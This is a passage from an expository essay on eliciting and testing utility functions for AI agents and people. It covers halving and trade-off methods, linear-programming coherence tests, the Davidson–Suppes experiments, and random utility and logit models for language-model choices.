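The check can also catch simple mistakes. Suppose the agent slips during the first search and we record $36 instead of $25. The next two searches give $9, which is halfway in utility between $0 and $36, and $64, which is halfway between $36 and $100. A toss between $9 and $64 has a certainty equivalent of $30.25 instead of the expected $36. So a failed check could mean that the agent doesn't maximise expected utility, or that it made an error early on. Repeating the first search is the quickest way to find out which.

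### Placing other outcomes on the scale

We can now measure the utility of outcomes that don't come in degrees, such as being allowed to finish a particular task. We search for the sum of money that the agent values as much as the outcome, which takes seven more choices and no gambles. If that sum is $40, the outcome has a utility of about 0.63.

If the agent prefers some outcome Z to $100, no sum on the scale matches it, but we can measure it using a coin toss between Z and $0. Suppose the agent values that toss as much as a certain $64, which has utility 0.8. Then half of u(Z) is 0.8, so u(Z) = 1.6. If Z is worse than $0, we use a toss between Z and $100 instead. If the agent values this toss as much as a certain $9, which has utility 0.3, then ½(u(Z) + 1) = 0.3, so u(Z) = −0.4. A single toss can measure utilities from −1 to 2.

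All of this assumes that the agent cares about the money, which is doubtful for a language model. In Fish and colleagues' prompts, a user has been offered two ways to receive money and wants to know which to pick, so the certainty equivalents describe a model's advice about someone else's money. Computing time might be a better unit of measurement for an AI agent, because the experimenter can actually provide it.

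### Comparing gambles with gambles

The halving procedure compares each coin toss with a sure sum. People tend to overvalue certainty, which psychologists call the certainty effect, and a model trained on human writing may do the same. Wakker and Deneffe's trade-off method avoids sure sums by comparing one gamble with another.

We first choose two small reference prizes, say $1 and $4, and a starting sum, say $25. We then search for the sum x₁ that makes the agent indifferent:

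½x₁ + ½($1) ~ ½($25) + ½($4).

The gamble on the left has the worse reference prize, $1 instead of $4, so x₁ has to be just enough better than $25 to make up for it. For our agent this means √x₁ − √25 = √4 − √1 = 1, so x₁ is $36. Then we replace $25 with $36 and search again, which gives $49. The steps from $25 to $36 and from $36 to $49 are equal in utility because each one exactly makes up for the same drop from $4 to $1, and we can see this without knowing the agent's formula. Repeating the search gives $64, $81 and $100. Reference prizes that are closer together give smaller steps and a finer scale.

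The coin doesn't have to be fair. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.4 to the side of the coin that carries the larger sums. The two searches then give $42.25 and $64, whose square roots are 6.5 and 8, so the steps are bigger than before but still equal. The weight can be anything above zero as long as it stays the same from one question to the next, so the experimenter can use events of unknown probability, such as whether a candidate will win an election. The method also works for an agent that weights better and worse prizes differently, provided that the reference prizes are both below every sum in the sequence or both above every sum.

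We can check the sequence by repeating part of it with another pair of reference prizes. If the lower prize is $9, the higher one must be $16 to make a toss between $36 and $9 as good as a toss between $25 and $16. The agent should then also be indifferent between a toss for $49 or $9 and a toss for $36 or $16. Köbberling and Wakker (2004), in *A Simple Tool for Qualitatively Testing, Quantitatively Measuring, and Normatively Justifying*, describe an informal experiment with fifty-fifty gambles that started from 10,000, used reference prizes of 1,000 and 8,000 to find four steps, and then repeated the sequence with a larger pair. The two sequences did not differ significantly, and the difference between them was smaller than the change in answers when the experimenters presented some of the questions differently.

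The trade-off method is inconvenient because we can't fix the top of the scale in advance. Wakker and Deneffe asked people about years of life, and had to drop four participants because no number of years was large enough to make them indifferent in the last question. The search also has no natural upper limit to start from. Bertani and colleagues began each search at the sum that gave both gambles the same average payout, moved it by a dollar at a time until the person's choice switched, and then adjusted it once by 50 cents. They allowed at most five choices per step.

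### Sure outcomes and accumulating errors

Wakker and Deneffe tried both methods on the same people. Their subjects imagined having one of two diseases and chose between operations that would leave them with different numbers of years to live. The trade-off method, starting from 6 years, gave marks that averaged 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years across 41 people. The experimenters then halved each person's range by comparing fifty-fifty gambles with sure outcomes. If people had been maximising expected utility, the three midpoints would have matched the first three marks. The midpoints averaged 10.1, 15.2 and 21.4 years, all significantly lower, as we would expect if people accepted too few years in order to be certain of them. In a second experiment, with sums of money, the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

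So the certainty effect can distort a halving scale for one kind of outcome and hardly affect it for another. We have no reason to assume a language model will resemble the people in the second experiment.

Halving does better on random error, though. Both methods use earlier answers to set later questions, so an error in one answer affects the marks that follow. Wakker and Deneffe expected errors to build up along a trade-off sequence, with the ninth value about three times as far off as the first. *Error Propagation in the Elicitation of Utility and Probability Weighting Functions* (Blavatskyy, 2006) showed that the errors are largest in the middle of the sequence once we fix the utilities of both ends.

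His model assumes that each answer is off by an independent random amount with variance σ², measured on the scale of the gamble's expected utility. With a fair coin and n steps, the utility of the i-th mark then has variance

4i(1 − i/n)σ².

The 4 appears because the sum we are adjusting counts for half of the gamble's value. An error in the gamble's value therefore becomes an error twice as large in the utility of the sum, with four times the variance. For eight steps, the variance ranges from 3.5σ² near the ends to 8σ² in the middle.

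In halving, each new mark takes on only half of the error in each of its two neighbours. With the same σ², the first midpoint has variance σ², the next two have 1.25σ², and none of the remaining four has more than about 1.8σ². The seven variances total 9.75σ², compared with 42σ² for the seven interior marks of the trade-off sequence. Halving also takes fewer choices, since the trade-off sequence needs eight searches, or 56 choices, to get seven interior marks.

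This comparison is only fair if the agent gives both prizes in a toss equal weight. If it doesn't, the analyst can first find another probability that the agent treats as one half, and use that to halve the intervals. This extra stage adds its own errors. Blavatskyy calculates that this approach has the smallest total squared error when the analyst wants 19 or more marks, provided that all types of question are equally error-prone and the trade-off questions use a probability to which the agent gives a weight of at most one half.

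For an AI agent, I would build the scale by halving and then test it with two trade-off searches, which takes 14 choices. On our agent's halving scale, $25, $36 and $49 have utilities of 0.500, 0.598 and 0.697, so the steps are almost equal, as they should be. If a real agent's steps were clearly unequal, we would suspect that the agent overvalues sure sums or weights the two prizes unequally.

### Choosing questions adaptively

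Halving takes many choices, largely because we locate each mark precisely before moving on to the next. We can avoid most of these choices by assuming something about the curve's shape. If we knew that u(x) was a power of x, the first midpoint would determine the whole curve. For example, if $25 were halfway in utility between $0 and $100, the curve would have to be a square root. We would then need only seven choices instead of 49, but if the assumption were wrong, the whole curve would be wrong.

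Bertani and colleagues assume only that the utility curve is smooth and never falls. They keep an upper and a lower bound on the utility of every sum, find the sum where the bounds are furthest apart, and ask a question that halves the gap there. After each answer, they recalculate both bounds along the whole curve. For a simulated expected-utility maximiser, ten choices brought the bounds within 0.1 of each other everywhere, and the fitted curve was off by 0.018 on average.

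*Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) reviews methods in which each answer rules out some of the possible utility curves and the analyst designs the next question to narrow down the rest. The paper's questions vary the probability as well as the sure sum, so we can't copy them exactly using coin tosses, but an analyst could restrict such a method to fifty-fifty gambles.

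The experimental evidence for adaptive questions is encouraging, but it comes from measuring how people weight probabilities. *Fast and Simple Adaptive Elicitations* reports that the adaptive procedure predicted new choices by a representative online sample more accurately than its alternatives did. Running the procedure twice takes about 21 questions, while running ordinary bisection once takes 25.

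The main danger is that a single wrong answer can rule out the true curve, and the analyst then chooses every later question based on that error. *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* raises this problem for consumer surveys and proposes allowing for errors when choosing questions. Bertani and colleagues tried adding three or five questions at the end to test the final bounds, but in simulations this improved accuracy only in some conditions, because the agent can get the extra questions wrong too. Chen and Liu instead fit the most likely curve to all the answers at once, so no single answer can rule out the true curve.

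Binary search has the same weakness, especially in its last few questions, where the agent is close to indifferent between the options. Buchanan and Foster found that changing an option's position in a list can change how strongly a language model favours it, but that this changes the model's choice only when the model is nearly indifferent. Asking every question in both orders guards against this, but raises the number of choices from 49 to 98.

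## When the outcomes are a short list

Halving works for money because there is always another amount between any two amounts. Most outcomes that researchers present to language models are separate sentences, and an agent may rank every sentence on a list strictly above or strictly below a given coin toss. The toss then has no certainty equivalent on the list, so the proof of Debreu's theorem fails at its first step. The theorem therefore guarantees neither that a utility function exists nor that there is only one. We can still ask fifty-fifty questions, but each answer only narrows the range of possible utilities.

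### What a few answers establish

When the agent has ranked three outcomes, such as the three holidays, the only informative question left is whether it prefers the middle one for certain or a toss between the other two. The ranking already settles every other comparison. For example, a toss between Cardiff and Bangkok beats one between Cardiff and Amsterdam because Bangkok beats Amsterdam. The answer to the one remaining question gives us one bit of information, and asking again adds none.

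On longer lists, every informative question compares a fifty-fifty gamble between two outcomes with something ranked between them. Each set of three outcomes gives one such question, which compares the middle outcome with a gamble between the best and the worst. Each set of four adds one more, which compares a gamble between the middle two with a gamble between the best and the worst. A list of n outcomes therefore has (n + 1)n(n − 1)(n − 2)/24 informative questions, which is 5 for four outcomes, 35 for six and about 2.6 billion for 500.

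Let A, B, C and D be four tasks that we could assign to an AI agent, in order of preference, and set u(A) = 1 and u(D) = 0. Here are the five questions and one possible set of answers:

| Question | Agent prefers | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| C or ½A + ½D | the toss | u(C) < ½ |
| ½B + ½C or ½A + ½D | ½B + ½C | u(B) + u(C) > 1 |
| B or ½A + ½C | the toss | 2u(B) < 1 + u(C) |
| B or ½A + ½D | B | u(B) > ½ |
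| C or ½B + ½D | C | 2u(C) > u(B) |

For an expected-utility maximiser, the last two answers follow from the other three, so they add no information. u(B) must be above ½, because u(B) + u(C) is above 1 and u(C) is below ½. And u(B) must be less than 2u(C), because 2u(B) < 1 + u(C) < u(B) + 2u(C).

If we plot u(B) on one axis and u(C) on the other, the possible pairs fill a triangle with corners (½, ½), (¾, ½) and (⅔, ⅓). The ranking alone allowed any pair with 1 > u(B) > u(C) > 0, and the triangle covers only 1/24 of that area. The agent should prefer an 80% chance of A, with D otherwise, to B for certain, because u(B) is below 0.75 everywhere in the triangle. We can't predict whether it would accept a 60% chance of A instead of B, and no further coin toss between two of these four tasks will settle it.

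We learn less about other agents' utilities. If an agent prefers ½A + ½D to B, and ½B + ½D to C, the remaining three answers follow from those two. We then know only that u(B) is between 0 and ½, and that u(C) is less than half of u(B).

### Testing a set of answers

There are 32 ways to answer the five questions. If we assume that swapping a prize for a better one always improves a toss, 20 of them violate transitivity. Ten of the remaining twelve fit some utility function. The other two are transitive and still incoherent. In one of them, the agent

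- prefers ½A + ½C to B,
- prefers ½B + ½D to C, and
- prefers ½B + ½C to ½A + ½D.

The first choice means that the step from B up to A is bigger than the step from C up to B. The second means that the step from C to B is bigger than the step from D to C. The third means that the step from D to C is bigger than the step from B to A, so the three comparisons form a cycle. The agent's ranking of the tosses themselves has no cycle, so a transitivity check would miss the problem, but a double cancellation check would detect it.

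For longer lists we need a general method. Each choice of a toss (x, y) over a toss (z, w) is a linear inequality in the unknown utilities, so we can look for the largest number t such that

u(x) + u(y) ≥ u(z) + u(w) + t

for every choice the agent made, with all utilities between 0 and 1. Linear programming is a standard technique for solving problems of this kind. We need the t because giving every outcome the same utility satisfies all the inequalities when t is zero, whatever the agent chose. If the largest possible t is above zero, the answers are coherent and the calculation produces a utility function that fits them. For the answers in the table it gives t = 1/9, with u(B) = ⅔ and u(C) = 4/9. If the largest possible t is zero, no utility function makes every chosen option strictly better than the rejected one.

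The method also works for gambles other than coin tosses. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, point out that when the probabilities are known, testing any finite number of binary choices for expected utility requires solving finitely many linear inequalities. They needed a new method only for experiments in which people divide a budget between assets, because a single choice from a budget reveals infinitely many preferences.

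When no utility function exists, there is always a proof short enough to check by hand. The logician Dana Scott gave the general condition for one to exist in 1964. Suppose we list any of the agent's choices between coin tosses, repeating some if necessary, with the chosen tosses on the left and the rejected ones on the right. If every outcome appears equally often on both sides, the condition requires the agent to have been indifferent in all of those choices. In the incoherent example above, A and D each appear once on each side, and B and C each appear twice, so adding the three inequalities would make 1 + 2u(B) + 2u(C) greater than itself.

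Expected utility implies Scott's condition, because we can add the inequalities in the same way for any set of choices. The converse also holds for a finite list, because if the inequalities have no solution, some combination of them must add up to a contradiction, and linear programming finds it. In *Minimal Conditions for Additive Conjoint Measurement and Qualitative Probability*, Narens (1974) describes Scott's approach to finite structures as essentially solving finite sets of inequalities.

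We can check that a ranking is consistent by looking at no more than three outcomes at a time, however long the list. Comparisons of differences are harder to check, as the philosopher Patrick Suppes explains in *Measurement*, a lecture published in 1972. He and Scott had proved that no finite set of conditions like double cancellation, which we can check a few outcomes at a time, is enough for finite lists of every length. As the list grows, Scott's condition requires checks that involve more and more outcomes at once. For any particular list, though, linear programming covers all of these checks in one calculation.

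The test quickly becomes more demanding as outcomes are added. An agent that answered the five questions about four tasks at random would pass with probability 10/32, or about 31%. With six outcomes there are 35 questions and four unknown utilities. Each question makes a flat cut through the four-dimensional space of possible utilities, and 35 such cuts divide it into at most 59,536 pieces, each matching one coherent set of answers. There are about 34 billion possible sets of answers, so fewer than two in a million are coherent. An agent that passes is therefore very unlikely to have done so by luck, but one careless answer could easily make a sensible agent fail.

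### Three ways to regain precision

We can add outcomes that come in degrees, such as amounts of money, to the list. If we include the amounts from a halving scale, which divide the utility range into eighths, then finding the two amounts that B falls between tells us u(B) to within ⅛. We can also do this without money by varying the outcome itself, such as the number of documents in a task, as long as the agent cares about that number.

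Another way is to nest the coin flips. Suppose u(B) is 0.64. The agent prefers B to a toss between A and D, so u(B) is above ½. Next we offer a gamble in which heads gives A and tails leads to a second toss between A and D. This gives A with probability ¾, so the agent prefers the gamble. In the third gamble, heads on the first flip gives A, tails then heads gives D, and two tails lead to a third toss between A and D. This gives A with probability ⅝, so the agent prefers B. Each extra flip halves the range, so seven answers locate u(B) to within 1/128 using only two other outcomes. The agent doesn't have to interpret a percentage, but it must treat a sequence of flips as a single gamble with the right overall chance of A.

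We can avoid the sequence by using a single draw from a longer list of equally likely tickets, where an outcome can be on more than one ticket. A draw from A, A and D is worth ⅔, so the agent's choice between that draw and B for certain shows whether u(B) is above or below ⅔. For the agent in the table, this cuts the triangle into two parts, one twice as big as the other. With 20 tickets, we can compare u(B) with any multiple of 0.05. But a list with thirteen A's and seven D's amounts to a 65% chance of A, and an agent that misjudges probabilities may misjudge this one too.

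Coherence is also simpler to define when tickets can repeat. *Orders on Multisets and Discrete Cones* studies rankings of lists in which items can appear several times, and notes that one condition is then nearly enough to guarantee additive utilities: adding the same items to two lists never changes which is better. If no item can appear twice, we need infinitely many further conditions to cover lists of every length. Allowing repeats helps because we can then join any two lists. If the agent prefers one list to a second, and a third to a fourth, it must prefer the first and third combined to the second and fourth combined. Any answers that violated Scott's condition would therefore lead the agent to strictly prefer a list to itself.

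### Equally spaced outcomes

The earliest solution was to choose outcomes for which the problem doesn't arise. In *A finitistic axiomatization of subjective probability and utility*, Suppes and his fellow philosopher Donald Davidson objected to theories that need infinitely many choices, because nobody can compare infinitely many alternatives. Physicists can justify treating time as a continuum because their measurements are so accurate, but Davidson and Suppes thought it was an open question whether choices could be measured like that.

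The central axiom is that neighbouring outcomes are equally far apart. If y comes immediately after x in the agent's ranking, and v immediately after u, the agent must be indifferent between a coin toss between x and v and a coin toss between u and y. We can then easily construct the utilities by numbering the outcomes from the bottom up. It is harder to show that no other numbers would do.

Davidson and Suppes excluded sure outcomes from the comparisons because an agent might like or dislike gambling itself, which would distort any choice between a gamble and a sure thing. With four outcomes, the axiom then gives only one comparison, ½A + ½D ~ ½B + ½C. This makes the top and bottom steps equal but doesn't determine the size of the middle step. A fifth outcome E adds ½B + ½E ~ ½C + ½D and ½A + ½E ~ ½B + ½D, which together with the first comparison make all four steps equal. So the theorem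 guarantees a unique scale only for five or more outcomes.

Equal spacing also simplifies the problem when options are made up of separate factors. *Additive representation for equally spaced structures* (1991) proves that one simple condition is then necessary and sufficient for additive utilities. The drawback is that we have to find equally spaced outcomes.

### The Stanford experiment

In a 1954 experiment at Stanford University, Davidson, Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel looked for equally spaced sums of money. They began with Ramsey's test for a one-half event (Davidson, Siegel and Suppes, 1955, *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*). Coins failed the test because most people in the pilot studies favoured either heads or tails, and odd and even numbers on a die failed too. They eventually had dice made with one nonsense syllable, such as ZOJ, on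 three faces and another, such as ZEJ, on the other three, choosing syllables that had almost no associations. All 19 subjects in the main experiment treated the two syllables as equally likely, to within a cent.

The subjects were male students who had signed up for odd jobs at a dollar an hour. When they arrived, the experimenters offered them the chance to gamble with two hours' wages instead. Winning or losing several times in a row affected people's choices in the pilot studies, so in the main part of the experiment the subjects made all their choices before rolling for any of them. The experimenters also alternated between three dice.

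They gave a loss of 4¢ a utility of −1 and a gain of 6¢ a utility of 1, then searched for four more sums, one at a time:

- a loss c such that a toss between c and a 6¢ gain was as good as losing 4¢ for certain, so u(c) = −3;
- a gain d such that a toss between c and d was as good as one between the 4¢ loss and the 6¢ gain, so u(d) = 3;
- a loss f such that a toss between d and f was as good as one between the 6¢ gain and c, so u(f) = −5;
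- a gain g such that a toss between g and f was as good as one between the 6¢ gain and the 4¢ loss, so u(g) = 5.

In each search, the experimenters adjusted a sum in whole cents until the subject's choice changed, which gave a lower and an upper bound. They used these bounds in the later searches, so the ranges widened. One subject's value for c was between −7¢ and −6¢, but his value for f could be anywhere between −18¢ and −7¢.

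These searches would produce numbers for almost anyone, so a series of further comparisons tested whether the subjects' choices were coherent. For instance, a toss between the 6¢ gain and f should be as good as a toss between the 4¢ loss and c. Fifteen of the 19 subjects passed every check. Of the other four, two had been reluctant to gamble with their pay, and two were very tense and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically.

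Fifteen out of 19 is a good result, but the test was more lenient than it sounds. Only the search for c used a sure outcome, so when the first check failed, the experimenters assumed that a taste for gambling had distorted c, changed it by a cent and tried again. They did this for about a third of the subjects. The wide ranges also made some of the later checks easier to pass.

The scales captured more than the value of the money. Someone who always took the higher average payout would have had c at −14¢, d at 16¢, f at −24¢ and g at 26¢. Only 20 of the 60 measured ranges included these figures. One subject had to choose between a toss for 6¢ or 11¢ and a toss that would lose him 4¢ or win him a larger sum. The second toss has the better average only if the larger sum is above 21¢, but he switched to it when that sum was between 14¢ and 18¢, as predicted from his scale.

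Eight subjects returned days or weeks later, two of them twice. In 42 of 48 comparisons, the new range overlapped the old one, and in 23 the two were identical. Four of the six comparisons with no overlap came from one student, who had some difficulty with English.

The experimenters also used the scales to measure how likely seven of the subjects considered an event with a true probability of ¼. They used three sets of prizes, and five subjects each gave answers consistent with a single probability, which was below ¼ for four of them. An analyst could use an AI agent's scale in the same way to measure how it weights other probabilities.

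Moscati recounts in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* that Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's influential 1957 textbook called the experiment "the most elegant in the area" but doubted that its measurements applied outside the laboratory. Davidson and colleagues were more concerned that they couldn't choose the outcomes in advance. They had to find them during the session, which is practical for money but not for most other things.

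### Measuring a fixed list

Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *Experimental Measurement of Utility by Use of a Linear Programming Model*, dealt with this problem by using gramophone records as the outcomes. Seven music students each ranked six records and then answered all 35 informative questions about them, along with 20 repeats and checks. At the end of each session, the student drew a number from a hat to pick one of these choices and received the resulting record.

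The 35 answers were rarely coherent. Davidson and Suppes therefore fixed the smallest utility step between neighbouring records at one and looked for the smallest number θ that made the inequalities solvable when added to the utility of each chosen side. They interpreted θ as a threshold, so that the student might choose either of two options whose utilities differed by less than θ. Any set of answers can be fitted if θ is large enough, so finding a utility function this way proves nothing until the function predicts new choices.

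A third session tested the predictions on new combinations of records from the first two. Where the difference was larger than the threshold, the predictions were right for 133 choices and wrong for 55. Without the threshold, they were right for 254 and wrong for 126, or 67% accurate. Predictions from the rankings alone were 66% accurate but covered only 136 choices. Without the threshold, the cardinal scale therefore covered almost three times as many choices with about the same accuracy.

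The main problem was that the students' tastes changed. Only one of the seven kept a consistent ranking across all three sessions, and the model predicted 48 of her 55 choices correctly. Another had heard some Handel sonatas the night before and said her opinion of Handel was in flux. Moscati suggests that most of the students found the records too similar. Another problem was that many different sets of utilities fitted each student's answers equally well. Davidson and Suppes used the first set they found, although they thought the centre of the possible range would have been better. In the first session, this made most of the steps in utility between neighbouring records equal, which they thought unrealistic.

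When the outcomes are sums of money, an additive threshold can also allow the agent to choose a toss that is worse whichever way the coin lands. *A Non-Linear Model for the Experimental Measurement of Utility* (Suppes and Walsh, 1959) gives an example in which winning 50¢ has a utility of 49, winning 45¢ has 46, losing 45¢ has −47 and losing 50¢ has −51. If θ is 8, the model allows the agent to choose a toss between winning 45¢ and losing 50¢ over a toss between winning 50¢ and losing 45¢. Suppes and Walsh instead multiplied the larger step in each comparison by a factor η, which rules out this choice because the worse toss has no advantage to multiply. The factor also stays the same if we change the unit of utility, so we can compare it across agents. It ranged from 1.0 to 1.9 for the eight sailors in their experiment.

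The sailors' scales predicted 306 new choices correctly and 222 incorrectly, a success rate of 58%. This was only slightly better than assuming that utility was proportional to money, which predicted 257 correctly and 191 incorrectly, or 57%. Both θ and η must be large enough to cover the worst conflict in an agent's answers, so a single careless choice can set the threshold for all the others.

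## Noisy answers and how many repetitions they require

Davidson and Suppes dealt with conflicting choices by adding a threshold large enough to account for the worst of them. The alternative is to treat every choice as partly random and estimate how likely the agent is to make it. This method suits people, who repeat an earlier choice between gambles only about 75–85% of the time, according to evidence that Chen and Liu cite. It also suits language models, because the software running a model usually picks each token at random, using the model's probabilities.

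### Random utility models

In a random utility model, the agent's value for each option is a fixed number plus a random error that changes with every choice. The agent picks whichever option has the higher total. Write V(a) for the fixed part and P(a, b) for the probability that the agent picks a over b. In the 1920s the psychologist L. L. Thurstone assumed that the errors followed a normal distribution. If they are independent and each has standard deviation σ, then

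P(a, b) = Φ((V(a) − V(b)) / (σ√2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. The √2 appears because the difference between two independent errors varies more than either error alone.

The logit model uses the Gumbel distribution instead, which has slightly heavier tails. If σ is now the scale of that distribution, the formula becomes

P(a, b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V(a) − V(b))/σ)).

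This is easier to use in terms of log-odds. The log-odds of a over b are the natural logarithm of P(a, b)/P(b, a), and in the logit model they equal (V(a) − V(b))/σ. Suppose the holidaymaker picks Cardiff over Bangkok 62% of the time and Bangkok over Amsterdam 82% of the time. The log-odds are 0.5 and 1.5, so the log-odds of Cardiff over Amsterdam should be 2, and she should pick Cardiff 88% of the time. If we set Amsterdam's utility at 0 and Cardiff's at 1, Bangkok's is 1.5/2 = 0.75. Thurstone's model predicts 89% instead of 88%, so telling the two models apart with choices like these would take a very large experiment.

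### Contradictions that noise can produce

Suppose the holidaymaker maximises expected utility, apart from logit errors. We ask her to choose first between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and then between two coin tosses, one for Cardiff or London and the other for Amsterdam or London. Both tosses give London half the time, so their expected utilities differ by only half as much as the utilities of Cardiff and Amsterdam. The log-odds of her choosing the Cardiff option fall from 2 to 1, so she picks the Cardiff toss only 73% of the time.

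If we ask each question once, she has a 24% chance of picking Cardiff and then the Amsterdam toss, and a 9% chance of picking Amsterdam and then the Cardiff toss. Either pair of answers violates independence, so she will look incoherent about a third of the time. The first violation will also be much more common than the second, as if it had a systematic cause.

*Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) discusses the same problem for an example related to Allais's. Many people prefer a sure payment to a gamble, but prefer the gamble when both chances of winning are reduced in the same proportion. Independent errors can produce this pattern even in an expected-utility maximiser. Echenique and Tserenjigmid therefore compare majority choices. An expected-utility maximiser should pick the safer option more than half the time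 in the original question if and only if it does so in the reduced one. They prove that this test is unbiased under several models of noise. The holidaymaker passes the equivalent test, since 88% and 73% are both above half.

Noise explains some of the violations experimenters have found in people, but not all. *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets* (Ryan, 2015) describes an experiment by Schmidt and Neugebauer in which 24 people answered the same 28 questions on three consecutive days. Most violations of independence came from people who had changed their answers to the questions involved. But when Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied the majority test to 143 earlier experiments, 41% still showed the usual effect and only 7% showed its reverse.

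We can use majority choices for coin tosses too. We ask each question many times, record which option the agent picks more often, and run the linear programming test on those majorities.

### Token probabilities as a logit

The last step in a language model's choice has exactly the logit form, as Buchanan and Foster show. The model gives each possible token i a score uᵢ, which programmers also call a logit. The software then picks token i with probability

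exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where τ is a setting called temperature. If the two options have the labels A and B, the sum cancels and the log-odds of A over B are (u_A − u_B)/τ. The scores correspond to V and the temperature to σ. Anyone who can read the scores can therefore calculate the choice probability exactly from a single query, instead of estimating it from hundreds of sampled answers.

This match isn't evidence that the model has utilities, because any two probabilities above zero have log-odds, even if the model's answers are arbitrary. We still have to test whether its log-odds for Cardiff over Bangkok and for Bangkok over Amsterdam add up to its log-odds for Cardiff over Amsterdam.

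The shortcut also fails if the model reasons before it answers. The scores then apply only to that reasoning, and on another run the model may reason its way to the other option. So we have to sample whole responses and count the answers.

### A utility scale from choice frequencies

Thurstone's model and the logit both assume a particular distribution of errors. Debreu proved a theorem that doesn't. It applies to an agent that must always pick one of the two options, so that P(a, b) + P(b, a) = 1. In Ryan's statement there are two further conditions:

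- The quadruple condition: for any outcomes a, b, c and d, P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) if and only if P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d).
- Solvability: if P(a, b) ≥ q ≥ P(a, c) for some q strictly between 0 and 1, there is an outcome e for which P(a, e) = q.

Then there is a utility function u such that

P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d),

and u is unique up to a positive affine transformation. Choice frequencies therefore define a cardinal utility of their own, without any gambles.

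The quadruple condition is necessary because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) can be rearranged as u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). Suppose an agent picks task A over B 70% of the time and C over D 60% of the time. It must then pick A over C at least as often as it picks B over D. If it picks A over C 65% of the time and B over D 80% of the time, no utility function fits.

Double cancellation isn't on the list because it was needed to make comparisons of differences transitive, and comparisons of probabilities are always transitive. With coin tosses, however, b and c can always be swapped, because we are comparing ½a + ½d with ½b + ½c, and the order of b and c makes no difference to a fair toss.

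With only three outcomes, a simpler condition is enough, which Davidson and Marschak (1958) call strong stochastic transitivity in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*. If the agent picks a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, then it must pick a over c at least as often as it makes either of those choices. The holidaymaker's 62%, 82% and 88% satisfy this, but she would violate it if she picked Cardiff over Amsterdam only 75% of the time, because that is less than 82%.

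The theorem works badly when the agent always makes the same choice. Davidson and Marschak point out that a person will always take 6¢ over 5¢ and $5,000 over nothing, so the theorem would imply that the two differences in utility are equal. They suggest excluding such cases, but the axioms would then need revising. Reading a model's scores doesn't fully solve this problem, since a model could give 6¢ an overwhelming score just because the comparison is easy.

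*Choice-based cardinal utility* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2016) recounts a similar objection from the statistician Leonard Savage. A boy can hardly decide between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, but leans slightly towards the pony. He can hardly decide between the pony and a better bicycle either, but leans slightly towards the bicycle. Between the two bicycles, he doesn't hesitate. If each slight leaning is a 52% preference, the logit model predicts that he picks the better bicycle only 54% of the time. A much steeper curve than the logit could fit these three choices, but the same curve would have to fit all his other choices too. An AI agent could easily behave like the boy when choosing between two versions of a task that differ only in length.

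### Two scales that need not agree

We now have two cardinal scales, and neither of Debreu's theorems connects them. The gamble scale comes from which fifty-fifty gambles the agent prefers, and the frequency scale from how consistently it prefers one outcome to another.

The holidaymaker's choices between cities give Bangkok a value u of 0.75 on the frequency scale. They don't show her attitude to risk, because none of them involved a gamble. She would make the same choices between cities whether she evaluates gambles by the average of u, √u or u². But to give up Bangkok for a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, she needs at least a 75% chance of Cardiff if she uses u, 87% if she uses √u and 56% if she uses u². An analyst who fits utilities to a language model's choices between sure outcomes likewise can't tell from them how the model would evaluate gambles.

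At a temperature of zero, a model always picks the label with the higher score, so its choice frequencies are all 0% or 100% and can't yield a frequency scale. However, its choices between coin tosses can still yield a gamble scale.

To check whether the scales agree, we can set both to 0 for the worst outcome and 1 for the best, then plot each outcome's utility on the gamble scale against its utility on the frequency scale. If the points lie on the diagonal, a single utility function accounts for both kinds of choice. If the points between the ends lie above it, the agent is more cautious about gambles than we would expect from its choice frequencies.

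Davidson and Marschak derive a condition for testing this without constructing either scale. If one function governs both, then P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when the agent picks ½a + ½d over ½b + ½c at least half the time. The holidaymaker picks Bangkok over Amsterdam more consistently than she picks Cardiff over Bangkok. She should therefore choose Bangkok over a coin toss between Cardiff and Amsterdam more than half the time.

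Gambles with other probabilities require a stronger condition, a version of independence for choice frequencies. If the agent picks a over b at least as often as it picks c over d, this must still hold after all four are mixed with the same outcome in the same proportion. Ryan proves that, with this condition, strong stochastic transitivity can replace the quadruple condition.

Davidson and Marschak tested some consequences of the single-function hypothesis on 17 Stanford students. In a pilot study, students had almost always repeated their earlier answers, apparently because they remembered them, so the main experiment never asked the same question twice. The researchers sorted the questions into groups of three and counted how often a student's answers formed a cycle. Some groups tested whether preferences between gambles were transitive, and others tested whether comparisons of differences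 in utility were. Random answers would produce cycles in 25% of groups. If strong stochastic transitivity held and every permitted set of probabilities were equally likely, the figure would be 13.75%. The students' answers formed cycles in 13.4% of groups in the first session, 10.5% in the second and 7.4% in the third. This is good evidence against random choice but only weak support for a single scale, because an agent can avoid cycles and still have two scales that disagree.

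Baccelli and Mongin, like Fishburn, doubt that the gamble scale measures strength of preference. They doubt this of the frequency scale too, because its conditions only concern how often an agent picks something. They also point out that theorists developed random choice models for agents that have no stable ranking of the options, or that make mistakes in acting on one. It would be odd to credit such agents with a stable ranking of differences. Even so, agreement between the scales would be useful, because we could then predict choices between gambles from choices between outcomes.

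### Correcting for the order of the options

A model that favours whichever option comes first will appear to prefer it. Let L₁ be the log-odds of choosing X over Y when X comes first, and L₂ the log-odds of choosing X over Y when X comes second. If coming first adds a constant b to an option's log-odds, then L₁ is the true log-odds plus b and L₂ is the true log-odds minus b. This gives

corrected log-odds of X over Y = ½(L₁ + L₂), and b = ½(L₁ − L₂).

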